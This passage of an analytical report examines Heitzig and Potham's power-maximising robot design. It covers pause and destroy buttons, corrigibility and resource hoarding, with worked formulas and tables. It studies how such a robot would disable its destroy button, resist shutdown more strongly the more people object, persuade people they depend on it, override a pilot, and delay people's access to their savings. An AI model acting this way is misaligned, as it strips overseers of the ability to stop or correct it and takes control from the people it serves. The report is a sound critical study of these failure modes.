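Jacob Cannell, a LessWrong blogger whose AI safety ideas are the subject of *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, has defended this kind of refusal. He argues that nearly everyone who wants to die would rather have their suffering removed, if that were possible, and that an AI system with the right values would therefore prevent suicide too. This is a good argument for treatable depression but a much weaker one for suffering that nobody can relieve, and several countries allow euthanasia in such cases.

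The formula itself provides another partial reply, since the robot becomes more permissive as a person's other options disappear. For someone who can attain only two goals while awake, the exact condition with v = 1 and γ_r = 0.99 allows the pill if p is below about 0.3%, rather than below one in a million. For someone with only one attainable goal, it allows the pill at any p, because the coma takes nothing away. But the number of options a person has is a poor measure of their suffering, since someone in severe pain may still have hundreds of attainable goals.

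To take account of what the person wants, the designer has to give up some of the robot's neutrality between goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle ground in which the robot learns which goals are likely and weights them accordingly. The coma would then score well for someone who wanted it, because an attained goal counts fully. If the robot were more than 50% sure that the person wanted the coma, it would provide the pill at any γ_r. But the robot would then depend on guesses about people's wishes, which the original design was meant to avoid.

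### Pause and destroy buttons

The same calculation applies when the dangerous option is a button that switches off the robot. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who can attain y goals with the robot's help and x goals without it. The robot's contribution is d = y − x. The robot can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. It predicts that, if the buttons are enabled, the person will pause it at the next step with probability p and destroy it with probability q.

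Each enabled button gives the person something extra to choose, which the proof counts as one more goal. When x and y are large and ξη = 1, the robot prefers an enabled pause button to no buttons if

pγ_r d < 1

and it keeps the destroy button enabled as well only if

qγ_r(1 + d(1 − γ_r p)) < 1 − γ_r

The table gives both limits for d = 10. The limit on q assumes p = 0.01.

| γ_r | Allows pausing if p is below | Allows destruction if q is below |
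|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.091 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.010 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.0009 |

The discount factor has little effect on pausing, because the person can restart the robot at the next step, but a large effect on destruction, which removes the robot's help forever. With daily steps and the γ_r of about 0.999926 that ruled out a collapse within a century, q would have to be below about 0.25% a year. Making the robot protect the distant future therefore also gives it a stronger reason to avoid being destroyed.

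This incentive is weaker if the world model includes a chance that the robot will fail, because the robot might not have lasted anyway. For instance, by this report's own calculation, a 1% chance per step of breaking down permanently would roughly double the limit on q at γ_r = 0.99, to 0.0019.

#### Goals or bits

The units in the 2026 proof are inconsistent. The text describes x and y as individual power, which is measured in bits, but in the equations they are numbers of goals. The 2025 supplement explicitly uses numbers of goals, and the limits above make sense only in those units.

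The difference affects the conclusion. In the 2026 model, the buttons form a separate part of the world, and a goal can combine a state of the robot with anything else the person might want. Under the axiom that power adds across independent choices, a pause button should therefore add a whole bit, doubling the number of goals, instead of adding a single goal. If the robot's help is worth D bits, reworking the equations this way makes pausing acceptable when

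pγ_r(2^D − 1) < 1

A robot that doubles a person's options (D = 1) would then always allow pausing. With γ_r = 0.99 and p = 0.01, it would allow a destroy button if q were below about 0.0017.

If each button counts as one goal, the robot disables its buttons in many more cases. Suppose y = 100, γ_r = 0.99 and p = q = 0.01. In the 2025 supplement, the robot disables both buttons only if x is about 1 or less, meaning the person could do almost nothing without it. Under the 2026 equations, however, the limit is about 49. A robot that slightly more than doubled what someone could do would therefore disable its pause button if the person used it 1% of the time. A designer needs to settle how much a button adds to the person's power before relying on the claim that the robot generally allows pausing.

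#### The demand for an off switch

Many researchers want people to be able to stop or correct an AI system whatever it predicts about the consequences, a property called corrigibility. Heitzig and Potham hope that corrigibility will follow from their objective, so that designers don't have to impose it separately. In this example it follows only partly. The robot usually accepts being paused, but it treats people's ability to destroy it as one option among many and removes that option if they seem too likely to use it.

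This is worrying because people are most likely to want to destroy a robot when they think it is doing harm. A high q could be evidence that the robot has overestimated d. But in the model, q is only a prediction about behaviour and doesn't change the robot's estimate of how much it helps. If the robot wrongly believes it is very useful, its reason to disable the button gets stronger the more people object.

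Heitzig and Potham list refusing to be destroyed, or even paused, among the "maybe less desirable incentives" of their design. They add that the robot would refuse only when doing so increased human power by its own measure, so they leave open whether the behaviour is undesirable. But an off switch is useful precisely when that measure may be wrong. They also warn that training errors could give the robot a convenient but false world model, and call for independent researchers to look for ways the whole approach could fail.

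The designer can remove the actions that disable the buttons, as a binding commitment would. This is a better safeguard than adjusting γ_r because it doesn't depend on the robot's estimates of p, q and d. But the robot would still have an incentive to make people less likely to press the buttons, perhaps by persuading them that they can't manage without the robot, so Cohen and colleagues' concern about long-term planners thwarting human control would still apply.

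### Would people ever be allowed to use their power?

People also give up options in ordinary life, for example when they spend their savings. Cannell proposed that AI systems should maximise people's long-term empowerment, arguing that having more options later helps with almost any long-term goal. Critics replied that such a system would favour people accumulating resources and never spending them, and might even try to turn them into people who want power for its own sake.

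Du and colleagues observed something similar in a 2020 experiment with an assistant that helped people land a simulated lunar craft. When the assistant gave too much weight to empowerment, it overrode the pilot and hovered, because landing would have reduced the pilot's options. Cannell considers the game too short to be a fair test, because if it included limited fuel and life after the landing, hovering would lead to a crash and a long-term planner would land.

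He accepts that long-term empowerment favours saving over spending, but argues that many apparent sacrifices only exchange one kind of power for another. Someone who spends money on an evening with friends, for example, gains closer relationships. For the remaining cases, he suggests matching the system's discount rate to the human one, so that it gives up some long-term options for short-term ones as a person would.

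Heitzig and Potham's measure answers part of the objection, because it counts goals that people can attain. If the robot locked someone's savings away forever, the goals that depend on the money would have a capability of 0, and the savings would add nothing to the person's power. An attained goal also continues to count for as long as its result lasts, so someone who buys a house and can still do everything else has lost no power.

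But most choices exclude others. Suppose a person can afford exactly one of four things, such as a boat or a university course, and each would last forever. Buying one reduces their power from about 2 bits to 0. The measure doesn't include the value of having what they wanted, so the robot counts the purchase as a loss.

A simple model shows what the robot would do about it. The robot commits to a rule that releases the savings with a fixed probability at each step, and the person then buys what they want without error. As before, ζ = 2, η = ξ = 1, γ_h = 0.99 and the robot fully maximises. (The model and its results are not from the papers.)

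| γ_r | Average wait for the money (steps) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 25 |
| 0.99 | 44 |

The robot hoards resources for a time before letting the person spend them, and this wait grows with γ_r. At γ_r = 0.99, the person has 0.93 bits of power while waiting, less than half the 1.97 bits they would have with immediate access.

Matching the two discount factors, as Cannell proposes, doesn't solve the problem. They are equal in the last row of the table, where the average wait is a little over 60% of the time the person's own discounting takes to halve a goal's weight. With both set to 0.9, the average wait is 4 steps, which is also a little over 60% of that time. The robot counts an unused choice again at every step it remains open, so it gains from delay even if it is exactly as impatient as the person. For the robot to let people use their choices at once, γ_r would have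 to be much lower than γ_h.

Lowering γ_r that far would weaken the robot's protection against slow disempowerment. Cannell sees a related problem in his own proposal, because options are a good substitute for people's values only over long periods. He would prefer the system to learn what people want in the short term and use empowerment for the long term. A more direct remedy for Heitzig and Potham's robot would be to remove the actions that delay people's own purchases from those it can choose. γ_r could then be set to suit choices about the distant future.

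The concern that the robot would change what people want is less serious for this design. The robot predicts behaviour by averaging over possible goals, without tracking which one a person has, so by its own calculation it would gain nothing from replacing one goal with another. It could still have a reason to change people's habits, because its model of human behaviour includes them. If it could teach someone to hesitate before every irreversible choice, it might expect them to keep their options open for longer, but it would have to weigh this against the delay in reaching their goals.
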